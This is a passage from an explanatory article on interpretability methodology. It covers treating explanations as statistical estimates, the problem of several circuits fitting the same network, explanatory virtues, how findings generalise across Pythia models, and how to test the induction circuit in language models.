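*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with assumptions and a margin of error. They should specify

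- the questions the explanation has to answer, and how much each one counts;
- the hypothesis class, meaning the kinds of explanation they are willing to consider, such as circuits or linear rules; and
- a measure of the error when an explanation gives a wrong answer.

The best explanation is the member of the class with the smallest average error over the questions:

average error of e = the expected value of D(the model's answer to q, the answer e gives to q),

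where D measures the difference between two answers and q is drawn from the chosen questions. If even the best explanation has a large error, the class is unsuitable. If several explanations share the smallest error, the task isn't identifiable, and researchers should report all of them.

In the two-feature model, the formula x1 + x2 and the eight-box surrogate both have an average error of zero if the questions cover only the fourteen cases that occur. Adding a question about an input that never occurs, such as (3, −3), distinguishes them, because the surrogate gives the wrong answer.

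Under this approach, researchers can still choose questions or a class that favour the explanation they already prefer. The paper accepts this but recommends that they report the choice, so that readers can recognise it as an assumption. It exempts exploratory research, which produces hypotheses rather than testing them, and studies of what users understand.

Stating the question would also keep researchers from treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects. Reporting a margin of error would not correct that mistake.

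### When several circuits fit

In the network with a backup unit, u and v carry the same signal (0 or 1), and the output is the larger of their values. This network shows why richer questions matter. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The table also gives the answers to two further questions about forcing one unit to 1 when the signal is 0.

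| Proposed circuit | Gives the normal outputs | Right about forcing u to 1 | Right about forcing v to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| v alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| u and v | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three circuits reproduce the network's normal outputs: u alone, v alone, and u and v together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves the two single-unit circuits, and nothing about the network favours either. Forcing individual units to 1 rules out both single-unit circuits and leaves the one containing u and v, which is correct.

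With ten such units instead of two, every circuit with at least one of them would give the normal outputs. That makes 1,023 circuits, ten of them with only a single unit. The problem also arises outside invented examples. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. Many remained even when the researchers accepted only circuits that were both faithful and minimal.

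Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a completeness test for circuits that is stricter than checking the normal outputs. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its parts has the same effect on the circuit as removing those parts has on the whole network. The circuit with u alone fails, because removing u destroys that circuit but leaves the network working through v. The circuit with both units passes. A circuit with twenty parts has over a million such sets, so researchers can usually test only some of them.

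Several explanations that fit a network can all be true if they describe it at different levels. For the network that judges two pairs of objects, a list of the weights and the algorithm that checks each pair predict the same outputs wherever both apply. The algorithm that compares a with c is a rival to the pair-checking algorithm at the same level, and at most one of the two can be right about this network.

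A third possibility is that the network has redundant parts. "The output depends on u" and "the output depends on v" compete only if each means that the other unit doesn't matter. The true explanation is that either unit can raise the output to 1 on its own. Researchers who report only one of several incompatible circuits have therefore told readers which one their method happened to find. They can't claim to have found *the* circuit, though the network could still have a definite mechanism.

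### Choosing the better explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a real conflict of this kind, in which two research teams analysed the same model of an algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other. To help researchers choose in such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect explanatory virtues from four traditions. These are properties they believe make an explanation more likely to be true.

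| Tradition | What makes an explanation better |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It makes the observations probable, makes precise predictions and connects separate observations |
| Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and successful on new data |
| Karl Popper and David Deutsch | Evidence could refute it, and one can't easily adjust it to fit whatever happens |
| Hempel's account of laws | It appeals to general principles |

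Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of these mathematically. For instance, they measure how well an explanation connects observations by comparing the probability it gives to all of them together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each. If two coins always land the same way up, an explanation that says they are glued together gives each coin a 1/2 probability of landing heads, and also gives a 1/2 probability to both landing heads. That is twice the product of the individual probabilities, 1/4, which would be the probability of two heads if the coins were separate.

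An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it improves

log P(observations | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

A researcher who keeps adding exceptions to save an explanation improves the fit but has to pay for every exception in complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods, including clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. Clustering similar inputs gives simple, testable explanations, but these don't describe a causal mechanism. Sparse autoencoders are better at combining accuracy with simplicity, and the same features have to explain many inputs. But researchers can always add more features, and some features have little effect on the network's output, so the explanations may be too easy to vary. Circuit analysis does well on causal accuracy and testability but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study each circuit separately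 and have no general laws about which circuits to expect.

They are most positive about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy or both. One can prove that the two-feature model is perfectly accurate by checking all fourteen cases. Someone who knows that X1 = Y − X2 can prove it in one line, because X1 + X2 = Y, and the proof would be just as short if X2 had a million possible values. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

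The ratings are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements, and the weight they give to simplicity is open to question, partly because simplicity has several meanings. It can mean few parts, a short description or a short computer program that produces the explanation, and these measures can rank explanations differently. When Ayonrinde and colleagues judged sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features, they got a better basis for choosing how many features to allow and avoided some unwanted splitting of features.

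A deeper objection is that a simpler explanation needn't be more likely to be true. The circuit with u alone, for example, is simpler than the correct one. Van Fraassen would count simplicity as a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. The objection has some force for trained networks, because training doesn't necessarily produce anything simple. If Freeborn is right that many networks are patchworks, a short rule will often misdescribe how they work, however well it fits the examples.

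Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that simplicity is only one virtue, and that accuracy under interventions would rule out u alone. That is true, but then we are choosing the explanation by the interventions rather than by its simplicity. Simplicity is better evidence when we have an independent reason to expect a simple mechanism, such as a training penalty that favours one. Otherwise it mainly makes an explanation easier to understand and use, which is valuable but doesn't make the explanation true.

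### From one model to another

Even a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another. Researchers usually study a few models and hope to learn about many, but nobody has defined what a representative sample of language models would be. It is also unclear what it means for two networks to have the same circuit. Language models use attention heads, components that determine how much each word's processing draws on the words before it. The heads in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so it doesn't matter if similar heads are number 3 in one network and number 7 in another.

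Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways parts of different models may correspond. They may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, lie at a similar depth, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activity. A finding can carry over in some of these ways but not others.

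To test this, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token (a word or part of a word). He used four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. At 16 stages of training, he gave every model sentences from ten short stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 training steps, after roughly two billion tokens of text. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the highest score each model reached. Larger models developed attention heads with this behavior somewhat earlier and more strongly. The depth at which the heads appeared varied much more, especially between sizes.

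This is encouraging but limited evidence. All the models had similar designs and the same training data, so they were about as likely to agree as separately trained models can be. Trott also points out that a head must attend to the previous token to do the job he has in mind, but that attending to it doesn't prove the head does that job.

### Testing one circuit

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, organise such questions into five principles, which they derive partly from the history of neuroscience. Researchers should

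1. treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis;
2. distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses;
3. distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does;
4. work out how the parts depend on each other, as well as what each one does; and
5. look for what stays the same across conditions or networks, and then reconsider what they chose to study.

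A further principle applies to all five, that every result depends on how the researchers measured it.

Experiments on mice show why the fourth principle needs its own evidence. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. So either half can maintain the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one half would have shown much less about how the two depend on each other.

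The induction circuit is a good example for combining these tests because researchers have found it in many language models. Suppose "Mr Tolliver" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again later. At "Tolliver", one attention head, the previous-token head, stores the information that the preceding word was "Mr". At the second "Mr", another head, the induction head, uses that information to locate "Tolliver" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

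The first step is to state the task, which here is to predict the probability the model gives to "Tolliver", both normally and when researchers change particular attention heads. The candidate explanations are circuits of these heads, and a circuit's error is the difference between the probability it predicts and the one the model gives.

The researchers then need a rival explanation to compare with the induction circuit. A model might complete a familiar phrase because the phrase was common in its training data, without using the earlier part of the text. To rule this out, they can give the model a random sequence of words and then repeat it. The model should do well on the repetition if it uses an induction circuit, but not if it relies only on phrases from training.

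Researchers should also run the same measurements on untrained networks. In a sentence of 20 tokens, a head that divides its attention equally among the current token and all earlier ones would still give the previous token about 14% of its attention on average, so 14% is a more sensible baseline than zero. Trott's results help here because strong attention to the previous token emerged only during training.

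Researchers next intervene on the heads by blocking the information that passes from the previous-token head to the induction head. The induction head should then stop finding "Tolliver", and the prediction should become less likely. Switching off the induction head would show that it matters, but not that it uses this information to find "Tolliver". If the prediction stays just as likely, the explanation may be wrong, or other heads may be compensating. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that later parts of a network can partly make up for a missing head, by an amount that varies with the input. The researchers therefore have to block several heads together as well as separately, and report every set of heads that passes the test.

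Another useful check is to change the measurement. When Trott compared attention to the previous token with each token's attention to itself, his findings about timing stayed much the same, but those about position didn't. It is therefore safer to generalise about the timing of this part of the circuit than about its position.

The induction circuit carries over well between models. Trott cites studies that found induction heads in models of several sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths. These heads also always work with previous-token heads, but this is part of the definition of an induction circuit, so it isn't extra evidence. Hu and colleagues cite other circuits in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable as models grew or trained for longer, although the heads that carried it out changed. In such cases the algorithm is a better candidate for a general explanation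 than a list of heads.

Researchers have also made the bolder claim that induction heads help explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. This is a different phenomenon, so the claim needs its own tests. A head that copies "Tolliver" may contribute little when a model must learn a new classification rule from six examples. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads are involved.
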